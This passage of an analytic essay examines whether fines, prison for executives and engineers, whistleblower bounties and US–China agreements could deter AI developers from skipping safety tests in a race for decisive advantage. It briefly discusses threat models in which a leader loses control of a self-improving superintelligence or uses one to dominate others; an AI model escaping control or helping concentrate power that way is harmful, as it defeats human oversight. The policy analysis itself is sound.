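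Trade weakens the argument that the first to arrive would take everything. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and if other countries traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. A country therefore has to produce more than half of world output before it can leave the others behind. Forethought considers this plausible, because Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

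Forethought finds copying the most convincing objection. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, because factories, raw materials and workers are spread around the world. An American AI might teach a German firm to build robots in an existing factory, and those robots, along with any they built, would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid American companies from making many profitable sales. Forethought thinks that might happen if a small group seized power, or if an alliance of democracies set out to outgrow authoritarian states.

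A country with a temporary lead could also make it permanent by seizing resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. Forethought is unsure whether the leader could take more than its share.

For a single company the task is much harder. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's output, most of which depends on physical things. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of machines, buildings and other productive capital. If the company acquired $1 trillion of that capital, and it could copy itself every month, the company would have $512 trillion after nine months. Forethought itself estimated that physical capital would double about once a year soon after human-level AI arrived. At that rate the company would need more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion, even if everyone else's capital stopped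 growing, and it would have to keep its monopoly throughout.

Forethought called this unlikely but "surprisingly plausible". A later addition to the essay raises the odds because the company would by then have AI well beyond human level and might build physical capital faster. A company would also find it easier than a country to refuse trades that helped its rivals. But its government would have strong security reasons to intervene long before the company owned most of the world's factories.

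Arbel and Tokson also doubt the military route to decisive advantage. Many of China's nuclear weapons are not connected to networks, so even very advanced AI might not be able to disable them. Arbel and Tokson argue that no lead in a military race between great powers would last unless the leader used it to conquer or permanently cripple the other side.

### How a lead could leak away

Arbel and Tokson doubt that a lead would last, mainly because knowledge about AI is hard to contain. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI said little about how o1 worked, but the release alone showed competitors that the approach was effective. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that could do much the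 same.

Rivals can also train a model on the answers of a better one, a method known as distillation. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

Some leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Arbel and Tokson explain that those leads rest on factories, huge investments and skills learned on the job, whereas AI advances spread through papers, products and researchers who change employers. Automation might stop some of that spread. If AI did most of the research, few employees would know the secrets, and rivals would have few people to hire or bribe.

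They treat AI that improves itself as a possible exception, though only if its growth is exponential. But exponential growth would keep the leader's proportional advantage constant, and widening it would require faster growth. They also observe that multiplying computing power by a given factor always raises capability by the same amount, which they take as a sign of diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues include this relationship in their model and still find that acceleration is possible, because the outcome depends on how much research each step in capability makes possible.

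In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasise a different delay, in the adoption of AI. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because businesses have to turn new methods into products, retrain people and reorganise work, and institutions where mistakes can do serious harm, such as hospitals and banks, adopt new technology cautiously. Electric motors brought factories large gains only after owners redesigned the buildings around them, which took decades. If AI spreads as slowly, rivals will have time to catch up before the leader can turn a better model into economic power.

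Slow adoption is a strong argument against a quick economic lead, but an AI company can adopt its own tools at once. According to an OpenAI chart reproduced on the programmer Willison's blog (2026), the company's median researcher used almost no paid AI in February and about $600 worth a day by late August, which would come to about $150,000 over 250 working days. Slow adoption by hospitals would not prevent rapid acceleration inside an AI laboratory, though it would limit what the laboratory could do with the result.

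### What developers believe

Deterrence depends on the prize that managers expect, and some have described a very large one. In a pitch to investors that TechCrunch reported in 2023, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. By June 2026, nobody was that far ahead. Two companies were level at the top, and free models were four months behind.

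Dario Amodei was more tentative in January 2025, writing in an essay on export controls that, because AI can help to make better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Cunningham and colleagues report that in May 2026 Amodei's co-founder Jack Clark predicted a 60 per cent chance of an AI that could "autonomously build its own successor" by the end of 2028. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says such an AI could do enormous good for science and healthcare, but warns that people might find it harder to keep control.

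Outsiders have been more cautious. In August 2025 METR published a survey in which experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that the growth rate of effective computing, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with a record of accuracy gave 8 per cent. Most commentators still expect some change. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that automation will soon give each leading American laboratory the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of staff.

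Companies have reasons to exaggerate the prize in public, since a large one attracts investors and impresses governments, but their spending is harder to fake. Sam Altman wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the following eight years. That averages around $175 billion a year, nearly nine times its annual revenue rate at the time. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in being too slow.

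Such spending shows that managers expect a very large prize, but not what kind. Altman also expected OpenAI's revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030, and an ordinary business of that size could justify the investment. Chips and data centres keep some of their value even if the race brings less than hoped, and companies can often renegotiate long contracts. Cunningham and colleagues add that the laboratories fund most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue, so the sums partly reflect what investors believe.

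Zuckerberg's remark comes closest to the reasoning behind the argument about penalties. A manager who would rather lose $200 billion than arrive late is unlikely to run a three-month test just to avoid a $0.6 billion fine.

### Fear of a worse winner

A developer may race to keep a rival from winning, even if it doesn't want the prize for itself. In 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk, in an email that later came out in court, that somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway and it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI grew out of that conversation. Two years later its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". He shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind might create one, and he warned that the control Musk wanted over OpenAI could let Musk do the same.

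These emails are better evidence of belief than a pitch to investors, because the writers weren't selling anything to the public. Officials express the same fear about China. Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President JD Vance's warning that if America paused for safety, it might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

Fear of losing affects the deterrence condition in the same way as greed, because the prospect of a large loss raises V as much as the prospect of an equally large gain. Suppose a manager cares nothing for profit, values the harm from a rival's permanent domination at $100 trillion, and thinks the rival's victory would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to it. A shortcut that shifts one percentage point of the chance of winning from that rival to the manager's company is then worth $1 billion to the manager, more than the maximum EU fine.

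The value of the shortcut depends, however, on whose chances shrink. If half of that point came from a competitor the manager trusts, the shortcut would be worth only $500 million, and a fine of $600 million would deter it if the fine were certain.

Confiscating or sharing the prize does little to deter a developer with this fear, just as it does little to deter one that distrusts its rival's safety. An order to stop work would still hurt such a developer, because it makes the feared rival more likely to win. But a manager who sees the violation as a duty may also be more willing to defy the order.

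### How unlikely a decisive prize has to be

Suppose skipping a test raises a developer's chance of being first by one percentage point, and the leader earns an extra $150 billion a year for as long as it stays ahead. The $150 billion is invented, but at that rate a lead of a little over nine years would be worth $1.4 trillion, the valuation OpenAI was seeking. If rivals catch up after seven weeks, being first is worth only about $20 billion. Skipping the test is then worth about $200 million on average, and the maximum EU fine of $600 million is enough to deter it, provided the developer is certain to pay.

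The same fine does not deter the developer if it expects to lead for more than about 21 weeks, because the prize is then worth over $60 billion. The median model on Epoch's index led for seven weeks, but OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 together led for nearly 28. Whether an ordinary fine deters this developer could therefore depend on whether its managers expect to lead for about as long as the median model or as long as OpenAI did with those two models.

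Now add a small chance, d, that being first is decisive and worth $100 trillion. Write M for the ordinary market prize and W for the decisive one. The fine deters if

Δp × ((1 − d) × M + d × W) < q × F.

With a market prize of $20 billion, the fine exceeds the ordinary gain by $400 million. Raising the chance of winning a $100 trillion prize by one percentage point is worth $1 trillion, so the fine no longer deters once d, the probability that winning brings decisive advantage, is above 0.04 per cent, or one in 2,500.

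The table assumes the same $20 billion market prize and gives the highest chance of a decisive prize at which a certain fine still deters. The $90 million fine is the maximum for a 90-day first violation under New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0.

| Fine | Shortcut adds 0.1 points | Shortcut adds 1 point | Shortcut adds 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 million | 1 in 1,400 | Fails even if d is zero | Fails even if d is zero |
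| $0.6 billion (EU maximum) | 1 in 170 | 1 in 2,500 | Fails even if d is zero |
| $14 billion | 1 in 7 | 1 in 72 | 1 in 830 |

Even a very sceptical manager's estimate could exceed these limits. A manager might accept Clark's 60 per cent chance of an AI that can build its successor, but see only one chance in ten that this would leave rivals behind, one in ten that the company could turn the lead into domination, and one in ten that its government would let it keep the result. The combined chance is 0.06 per cent, or about one in 1,700, which is still too high for the EU's maximum fine to deter a one-point shortcut.

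Even if no developer could win a decisive advantage, the fine would fall far short of deterring one that expected its commercial lead to last nine years. Arguments that nobody can dominate the world therefore give little reason to think fines would work, unless they also show that ordinary commercial leads are short.

The calculation assumes that managers multiply tiny probabilities by vast sums, and most people don't. Someone who ignores any chance below 1 per cent would treat any d that small as zero. A person also wouldn't value $100 trillion 5,000 times as much as $20 billion, since nobody could spend either sum. If the manager valued the decisive prize at only 100 times the market prize, the limit for the EU fine and a one-point shortcut would rise from one in 2,500 to about one in 50, and the sceptical manager would run the test.

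## Sanctions on executives and engineers

A manager who values $100 trillion only a hundred times as much as $20 billion, though it is 5,000 times the money, is easier to deter than a company that values every extra dollar equally. Shareholders as a group may want a second trillion dollars about as much as the first. But the manager who decides to skip a safety test, and the engineers who carry on without its results, will receive only a small part of the prize, and past some point more money would barely change their lives.

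Raising a fine beyond what the offender owns adds no deterrence, whereas prison takes away freedom, which almost everyone has and few would sell. Since a company cannot go to prison, the threat would have to fall on the people who make and carry out its decisions. If it did, the size of the company's prize might matter much less.

### When the state should punish employees too

The state may need to punish employees even when their company has to pay for all the harm it causes. Such a company has reason to discipline its own staff, but *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) argues that its power over them is limited. Dismissal hurts little if the employee can easily find another job, and a lawsuit cannot recover more than the employee owns.

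In one example, an employee can spend $2,000 on precautions that cut the chance of a $500,000 accident from 4 per cent to 1 per cent. The precautions save $15,000 in expected harm, so the employee ought to take them. The worst the company can do after an accident is withhold the employee's wage. To leave a careful employee with an expected $30,000 after paying for the precautions, it would have to offer $32,323, payable only if there is no accident. A careless employee could expect $31,030 from the same offer, so the employee skips the precautions.

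If the state can fine the employee $100,000 after an accident, the company raises the wage to $33,333 to make up for the risk. A careful employee still expects $30,000 and a careless one only $28,000, so the employee takes care. The company also gains, because its costs per employee fall from $50,000 to $38,000. Polinsky and Shavell would also deduct the employee's fine from the company's damages, so that the two together equal the harm.

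The state can collect more than an employer because it can jail people who don't pay, which pushes them to borrow from friends and relatives. If fines still deter too little, Polinsky and Shavell would add prison sentences. They would punish employees only for falling below a required standard of care, but make the company pay for accidents even when its staff had been careful. Employees could avoid punishment by meeting the standard, so the threat would deter them without the state having to imprison many people. Under this rule, an AI engineer who ran the required test would be safe from prosecution whatever the model did later.

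The previous model assumes that the company wants its staff to be careful, but in a race the company may want them to skip the test. *Targeting Employees for Corporate Crime and Forbidding Their Indemnification* (Mullin and Snyder, 2005) models a crime that benefits the company's owners. The employee gains nothing from it directly and commits it only if the company makes it worthwhile. Punishing the employee therefore raises the amount the company must pay to have the crime committed, which helps most when the company could not pay a large enough fine.

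Mullin and Snyder also allow for courts that sometimes punish innocent companies. A guilty company has to pay its employee more, and a heavy fine on the employee can take away that extra pay. The same nominal fine therefore costs a guilty company more than an innocent one, so the state can keep its fines lower overall and is less likely to bankrupt an innocent company.

### A founder, an executive and an engineer

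Let v be what winning is worth to one person and C what a conviction would cost that person, counting lost freedom, earnings and reputation. Let q now stand for the chance that the person is convicted. For someone who decides whether the company breaks the rule, the threat fails when

Δp × v > q × C.

This condition has the same form as the company's, but v and C vary greatly from person to person. Suppose two companies are level, and skipping the test raises one's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent.

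An executive at that company has $100 million and holds 0.01 per cent of the shares, so winning the $1.4 trillion prize would bring her another $140 million. A prison sentence would be as bad for her as losing half her wealth. If every dollar counted equally, the extra ten points' chance of winning would be worth $14 million to her and the sentence would cost her $50 million, so she would run the test if the chance of conviction were above 28 per cent. If instead each doubling of her wealth were worth the same to her, a 13 per cent chance of conviction would be enough. Going from $100 million to $240 million is about 1.26 doublings, so a ten-point higher chance of that gain is worth about 0.126 doublings, while the sentence would be as bad as losing one doubling.

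A founder who expects to hold power is harder to deter, because power may not lose its appeal as he gains more of it, the way money does. If he values winning five times as much as he fears prison, the chance of conviction has to exceed 50 per cent to deter him. If he values it more than ten times as much, he will skip the test even if prison is certain.

An engineer's position is different because if he refuses to work on the untested model, the company will give the work to someone else and its chance of winning will hardly change. He loses only the pay he gives up by leaving, perhaps $100,000 if other laboratories want to hire him. If a conviction would cost him $3 million, he will refuse once the probability of conviction is above about 3 per cent.

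| Person | Chance of conviction needed to deter | Chance needed if a win brings a pardon |
|---|---|---|
| Founder who values winning at five times the cost of prison | 50% | No chance is high enough |
| Executive with 0.01% of the shares | 13% | 32% |
| Engineer who can easily change jobs | 3% | 8% |

The last column assumes that a winner could get everyone involved pardoned, so that people go to prison only if their company loses, which happens 40 per cent of the time. A winner might need far less than a decisive strategic advantage to obtain a pardon. In October 2025 Trump pardoned Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, who had pleaded guilty to failing to maintain adequate controls against money laundering and had served four months. But a US president can pardon only federal offences, so a conviction under state law would stand. This is an argument for state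 criminal penalties, which the RAISE Act does not contain.

Engineers are easy to deter only if they would lose little money by leaving. AI companies pay employees much of their salary in shares that they receive over several years, and those who leave lose the shares they have not yet received. An engineer who would forfeit $2 million by refusing would need to face a 67 per cent chance of conviction to be deterred. A law could remove much of this obstacle by letting employees keep these shares if they lose their jobs for refusing an illegal order.

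Deterring engineers may be enough to stop a company that cannot break the rule without them. Whether it needs them depends on how the law defines the offence. One manager can cancel a test, but hundreds of people may have to work on the model afterwards. If the offence is to continue training or to release a model that has not passed its test, every engineer who knowingly helps risks punishment, and even an ambitious founder can do little without staff. Automation would weaken this deterrent, since a company whose AI did most of the research would need fewer people to break the law.

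Some people would accept prison to keep a feared rival from winning, because for them v includes the harm they think they are preventing, and perhaps no sentence would outweigh that. But a company would need many such people, and some of its staff believe the opposite. An OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer support a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The engineer said the current course would most likely result in an existential catastrophe.

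Engineers might also move abroad, but those who intend to obey have little reason to leave if the offence is clear. If the chance of a wrongful conviction is one in 1,000, the expected cost to an honest engineer is $3,000, which is trivial compared with the pay at a leading laboratory. At one in 100 it is $30,000, and a vague offence could raise it further. Polinsky and Shavell warn that fear of mistaken convictions can make employees too cautious or drive them out of worthwhile work. Engineers who want to break the rule would need to find a company abroad with enough computing power.

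### Paying people to take the risk

Companies routinely protect their managers from personal liability by reimbursing them (indemnification) or buying them insurance. Mullin and Snyder cite a 2002 survey in which 98 per cent of US companies with more than 500 shareholders had liability insurance for directors and officers. State laws forbid both forms of protection for wilful crimes. But the legal scholar Christopher Stone argued in 1980 that companies could often pay anyway, because many offences require little proof of intent and companies did not have to report the payments to the government.

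If engineers will accept money for the risk of conviction, personal liability has the same weakness as a fine, because an AI company could pay them enough to take the risk. Suppose a company needs 200 engineers, each of whom faces a 10 per cent chance of a conviction that would cost them $3 million. Paying each of them $300,000 for the risk would cost $60 million in total, while the shortcut is worth about $140 billion to the company. Even if each engineer demanded $50 million, the company would pay $10 billion and still gain about $130 billion.

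Personal liability can still deter employees when the company can't buy their consent. The company can't serve a prison sentence for them, and some people would refuse to risk one at any price. Employees who accept an offer of money have to trust the company to pay, because no court will enforce a contract to commit a crime. The offer is also evidence, and the company would have to make it to 200 people, any of whom could take it to the authorities.

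Mullin and Snyder found that banning companies from reimbursing their employees' fines is usually inefficient. A ban raises the cost of crime for guilty companies, but it burdens honest ones even more, because their employees then bear the whole risk of a mistaken conviction. They found that a ban helps in one case, when prosecutors offer an employee a smaller fine in return for testimony against the company. That offer is worthless if the company will pay the fine anyway. In a race, such testimony would be especially valuable if it came early enough for the regulator to stop the work.

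The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has barred some people who settle with it from seeking reimbursement or insurance money for their fines. An AI regulator could do the same in individual cases without a general ban on such payments.

### What personal liability has achieved elsewhere

The most extensive record of imprisoning executives comes from price-fixing cases. Seven executives went to jail for 30 days each after the electrical-equipment conspiracy of the 1950s. Congress made price-fixing a felony in 1974 and raised the maximum sentence from three years to ten in 2004. The average sentence rose from about eight months in the 1990s to about 20 months in the 2000s.

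American prosecutors say they have found international cartels that fixed prices in Europe and Asia but left out the United States because their members feared prison there. The comparison is useful because the same people faced prison in one market and mostly company fines in the others. But the evidence comes from officials with an interest in the result, and nobody knows how many cartels the threat of prison failed to deter. Price-fixers also worked for companies that expected to exist for decades, and their profits were small compared with the prize in an AI race.

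The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports. Anyone who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison, or up to 20 if they do so wilfully. The aim is to stop executives from claiming they didn't know what their accountants were doing.

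Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. His hospital company, HealthSouth, had overstated its earnings by more than $2 billion. Five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, and several testified that Scrushy had known of the fraud, but the jury acquitted him in 2005. Even when an executive has certified a false document, prosecutors must prove that the executive knew it was false.

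Investors may not have learned much from the certificates either. In 2002 the SEC ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, compared the share prices of companies that certified on time with those of companies that did not, and found no significant effect for either group. The study measured investors' reaction, though, and executives may still have checked the accounts more carefully before signing.

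Britain went further in dividing up responsibility. Under its Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. Regulators can fine managers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent problems in the areas they are responsible for. In a survey that the Bank of England's regulatory arm published in 2020, about 95 per cent of firms said the rules had improved individual behaviour, although they were answering their own regulator. The government also made it a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, to cause a bank to fail through a reckless decision, but prosecutors had brought no cases by 2025.

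The British system addresses a problem that Polinsky and Shavell describe, in which an employee escapes blame because he can hide what he did or nobody can tell which member of a team was at fault. The same problem would arise if an AI company decided over a dozen meetings to skip a test. With a written list of responsibilities, the state would know in advance who was accountable for that decision.

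### Certainty and severity

The bills that would imprison AI developers attract attention for the length of their sentences, but research on crime suggests that the certainty of being caught deters far more effectively than a harsher punishment. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reached this conclusion in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of the field, and it supports the pattern that Becker saw in earlier studies.

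California's "three strikes" law shows that a very long sentence can add little deterrence. It set a minimum of 25 years to life for a third felony by someone with two serious or violent convictions. In *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (2007), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared people who had two such convictions with similar people who had been tried for two such offences but convicted of only one. The threat of a life sentence reduced felony arrests by only 17 to 20 per cent.

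Small but near-certain punishments looked much more effective in Hawaii, where a judge began sending people on probation to jail for a few days as soon as they failed a drug test or missed an appointment. Hawken and Kleiman (2009) randomly assigned 493 people to this programme, known as HOPE, or to ordinary probation. After a year, 21 per cent of the HOPE group had been arrested for a new crime, compared with 47 per cent of the others. But Lattimore and colleagues (2016) tested the approach on about 1,500 people in four other places and found no overall reduction in new arrests.

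These studies involve people very different from the staff of an AI company. An engineer with a good career has more to lose from a short sentence than someone who has already been to prison, which suggests that even a few months might be enough if there were a real chance of conviction. If a conviction would cost the engineer in the example above $3 million, believing that he has a 3 per cent chance of being convicted is enough to deter him. Doubling the sentence does little if he expects the regulator never to find out.

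On that view, one of the more useful developments in New York is a new AI enforcement unit. The state's attorney general announced it in November, according to the National Law Review. Its effect will depend on how often it opens investigations and how quickly it finishes them.

### Bills that would punish individuals

Several proposals in Congress would make individuals criminally liable. The harshest is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September. It would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, according to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a document from Sanders's office. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department writes safety rules.

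Under that bill, certain company decision-makers, and individuals unaffiliated with any company, could face up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit assets and intellectual property connected with the violation. Like confiscation of the prize, forfeiture takes more when more is at stake. But the prison terms seem aimed mainly at decision-makers, who are harder to deter than the engineers who carry out their orders. The bill remained in committee after its introduction and will lapse when this Congress ends in January.

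Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a narrower law against hacking by AI agents. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards on an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Murphy said it would force the heads of big AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time".

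Without the words "had reason to know", the bill would punish only developers who knew what their agents could do, and a manager could avoid liability by skipping the safety test. The bill's standard is closer to the one that Polinsky and Shavell recommend for employees, because a developer with reasonable safeguards is not liable. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to block offenders. But the bill covers only hacking, so it would not reach a developer that skipped testing whether its agents could help with biological weapons.

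Representative Ro Khanna's planned bill would also apply to engineers, because it would punish acts, such as disabling a safeguard, that an engineer can recognise and refuse to commit.

Like Sarbanes-Oxley, New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would require a senior officer to certify a developer's filings, which would include quarterly reports on research done by AI, according to PYMNTS. The bill's daily fines fall on the company, but New York already makes it a felony to file a document with a public office knowing that it is false and intending to defraud the state. A certifying officer who hid a skipped test could therefore be prosecuted. Prosecutors would have to prove what the officer knew, as they failed to do in Scrushy's case. An officer who signed without reading the test results would be harder to convict, so the certificate should also require the officer to have checked them.

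### Rewards for informers

Prosecutors can convict somebody for skipping a test only if they find out about it, and the company's own staff are the people most likely to tell them. Suppose each employee who knows of a violation has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it while the race is still on. With 32 such employees, the chance that at least one reports is over 27 per cent, which is enough for a one-year stop to deter a level racer. With 100 employees, it is 63 per cent. The chances are not independent in practice, because people who work together tend to share loyalties and fears, but the calculation shows why a violation that needs many people is hard to hide.

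Employees who report their company often suffer for it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17 per cent of them to light. In 82 per cent of the cases that named the employee, the employee said they had lost their job, left under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

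Legal protection is meant to make reporting less risky for employees, and California's SB 53 already protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would also protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). But under that draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to block a model, and only if the model might soon cause a disaster that cost over $1 billion or killed or badly injured more than 50 people. A report of a skipped test would rarely meet that standard, so the employee would take a risk without being able to get the work stopped.

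Money can also encourage people to report wrongdoing. Under the US False Claims Act, a private person who sues on the government's behalf over fraud against it can keep 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. Healthcare employees are more likely to qualify because their companies do much of their business with the government. Dyck and colleagues used this difference to estimate the effect of a reward, and found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare and 14 per cent in other industries. Healthcare may differ in other ways too, but the gap is large.

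The SEC likewise pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. If California paid 30 per cent of its fines under SB 53, a whistleblower could get at most $300,000, which may be less than the value of the shares they would forfeit by losing their job. Thirty per cent of a $600 million fine would be $180 million. Larger fines on companies would therefore help even where they are too small to deter the companies, because they would fund larger rewards.

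The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a more radical version, called a fine-insured bounty. Whoever proves an offence receives the whole fine, and everyone has to carry insurance that pays it if they are convicted. Insurance makes it possible to fine people more than they own. It also gives insurers a reason to watch their customers, and they would charge a higher premium to someone who bought large numbers of AI chips without explanation.

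A bounty makes a violation by AI developers harder to hide as the team grows. Suppose 20 people take part in one and each owes a $500,000 fine. An engineer who reports the group gets his own fine back and collects $9.5 million from the other 19. To keep everyone quiet, the company would have to offer each of the 20 at least that much, or $190 million in all. This cost grows roughly with the square of the team's size, reaching about $20 billion for 200 people and about $140 billion for 530. The last figure is enough to cancel the whole gain from a ten-point shortcut, although the fines total only $265 million.

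The bounty arrangement is the only one in this section that makes buying off the staff expensive compared with a $1.4 trillion prize. It would fail against a $100 trillion prize unless the fines or the team were larger, and a company could respond by telling as few people as possible. The calculation also assumes that loyalty and fear have no effect on the staff, and that the company knows it has to outbid the bounty for every one of them.

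Large bounties would also create dangers. An engineer could encourage colleagues to break the rule and then report them, since his own fine would cost him nothing. Others might make false accusations in the hope of a settlement. The effect on safety work could be worse, because engineers who fear that a colleague will hand over their emails for a bounty may stop writing down their doubts about a model. A law could bar payment to anyone who planned the violation, as the SEC refuses to pay informers with a criminal conviction related to the case, but investigators would then have to establish who planned it.

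## Agreements between rival states

A state can fine, stop or imprison only people and companies within its reach, and some of the strongest AI developers are in other countries. When a regulator halts a domestic company, its foreign rivals carry on.

### One country acting alone

Suppose two American companies each have a 40 per cent chance of being first and a Chinese company has a 20 per cent chance. If the US government permanently stops one American company, and the other two companies gain in proportion to their chances, the Chinese company's chance rises to 33 per cent. For a government that values an American victory at $100 trillion, enforcing its law this way has an expected cost of about $13 trillion. If there were only one American contender, and it and the Chinese company each had a 50 per cent chance, permanently stopping it would have an expected cost of $50 trillion.

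A government may decide not to enforce the law if stopping a developer would set the country back against a rival state, and developers will expect this. The threat to stop a company is most credible when another domestic company could replace it, and least credible when the company is a national champion.

Companies also have less reason to obey. If a developer runs the three-month test while an equally advanced foreign rival skips it, the developer's chance of winning falls from 50 to about 40 per cent. Its managers may see skipping the test as a patriotic duty.

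Opponents of a moratorium argue that a country that pauses alone helps its rivals. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all mental work, until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public supports it. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that pausing alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, quote him and ask whether the objection holds if the United States and China both stop.

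### What an agreement changes

Suppose the United States and China agree that every developer must run the test. In the bell-curve model of two evenly matched rivals, the agreement doesn't reduce the gain from cheating, even though the test slows the rival too. Cheating raises a developer's chance of winning from 40 to 50 per cent if the rival skips the test, and from 50 to 60 per cent if the rival runs it.

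The agreement removes the defensive reason to cheat. A developer no longer has to skip the test to keep up with its rival, and it has less to fear from the rival building an unsafe AI. In RAND's two-country model, this cut the penalty needed for restraint from 16 to just over 6.

An agreement also lets each country respond in time if the other cheats. Suppose both have halted work and one secretly resumes. Once the other notices, it resumes too, so the cheater keeps only the head start it gained while undetected.

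| Time before the rival notices and resumes | Cheat's chance of winning | Value of the gain if the prize is $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 51.5% | $1.5 trillion |
| 1 month | 53% | $3.3 trillion |
| 3 months | 60% | $10 trillion |
| 6 months | 69% | $19 trillion |
| 1 year | 84% | $34 trillion |

Even a two-week head start is worth more than any fine a company could pay, so early detection deters cheating only if the cheater also loses something when the agreement collapses. If both states prefer a joint halt to an open race, the cheater does lose, because its cheating restarts the race. This punishment has advantages over a fine because nobody has to collect it from the winner, it takes effect before anyone has won, and it is harsher when the race is more dangerous.

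An agreement can also make domestic penalties more credible. If China stops Chinese companies that break the rule, the United States loses less by stopping American ones. The treaty binds only governments, so each still needs fines, orders to stop or prison sentences to make its own companies comply.

### The same temptation for governments

A government that expects decisive advantage from winning has the same reason to break a treaty as a company has to break a law, and no world court could make the United States or China comply by fining them. Trade sanctions are the nearest substitute. China's economy produces roughly $20 trillion a year, so an embargo that cut output by 5 per cent would cost it $1 trillion a year. A ten-point gain in the chance of a $100 trillion prize is worth $10 trillion, so the embargo would take ten years to cancel that gain, and China might win long before then.

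Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wants America to race, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the prospect of a decisive advantage makes arms control unstable in a close race, because breaking out of a treaty would be too easy and each side would fear that the other was about to do it. His argument has some historical support. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, in 1972 and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme.

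In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that the first state to build superintelligence might be able to defeat every other military, and that states are rational and care most about their own survival. They argue that a state that believes this should want to avoid the race.

One reason for rival states to reach an agreement is the risk of war. A superintelligence that could disable a rival's nuclear weapons would threaten that rival's existence, so the rival would have grounds to attack data centres and chip factories before the project finished. The leader could escape this danger only if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence meant, if it could hide the project, or if its rivals thought they might still win. If its rivals didn't understand, there would be no foreign race to fear. Hiding a project of that size is unlikely to work. For rivals to think they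 might still win, the race would have to be so close that nobody would have time for safety.

The leader might also lose control of what it builds. Katzke and Futerman argue that only a sudden leap in ability could bring decisive advantage, because rivals would match gradual progress. They argue that such a leap would leave the least time to work out how to control the system. Even a controlled superintelligence would give a few people the means to take over their own country.

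One paper concludes that two rival states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In its example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table, read in the usual way, gives the 2 to the state that holds back, which contradicts the text.) If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability w, it can expect 10w from holding back and 1 + w from racing. It should hold back if w is more than one in nine, so even very imperfect verification could give it enough confidence to do so.

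That conclusion depends heavily on valuing racing alone at 2. If it were worth 9, the state would need to be 50 per cent sure that its rival would hold back, and at 9.9 it would need to be 91 per cent sure. Above 10, no amount of trust would be enough, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman have good reasons for choosing a low number, but a government confident in its engineers and its secrecy could easily choose a higher one.

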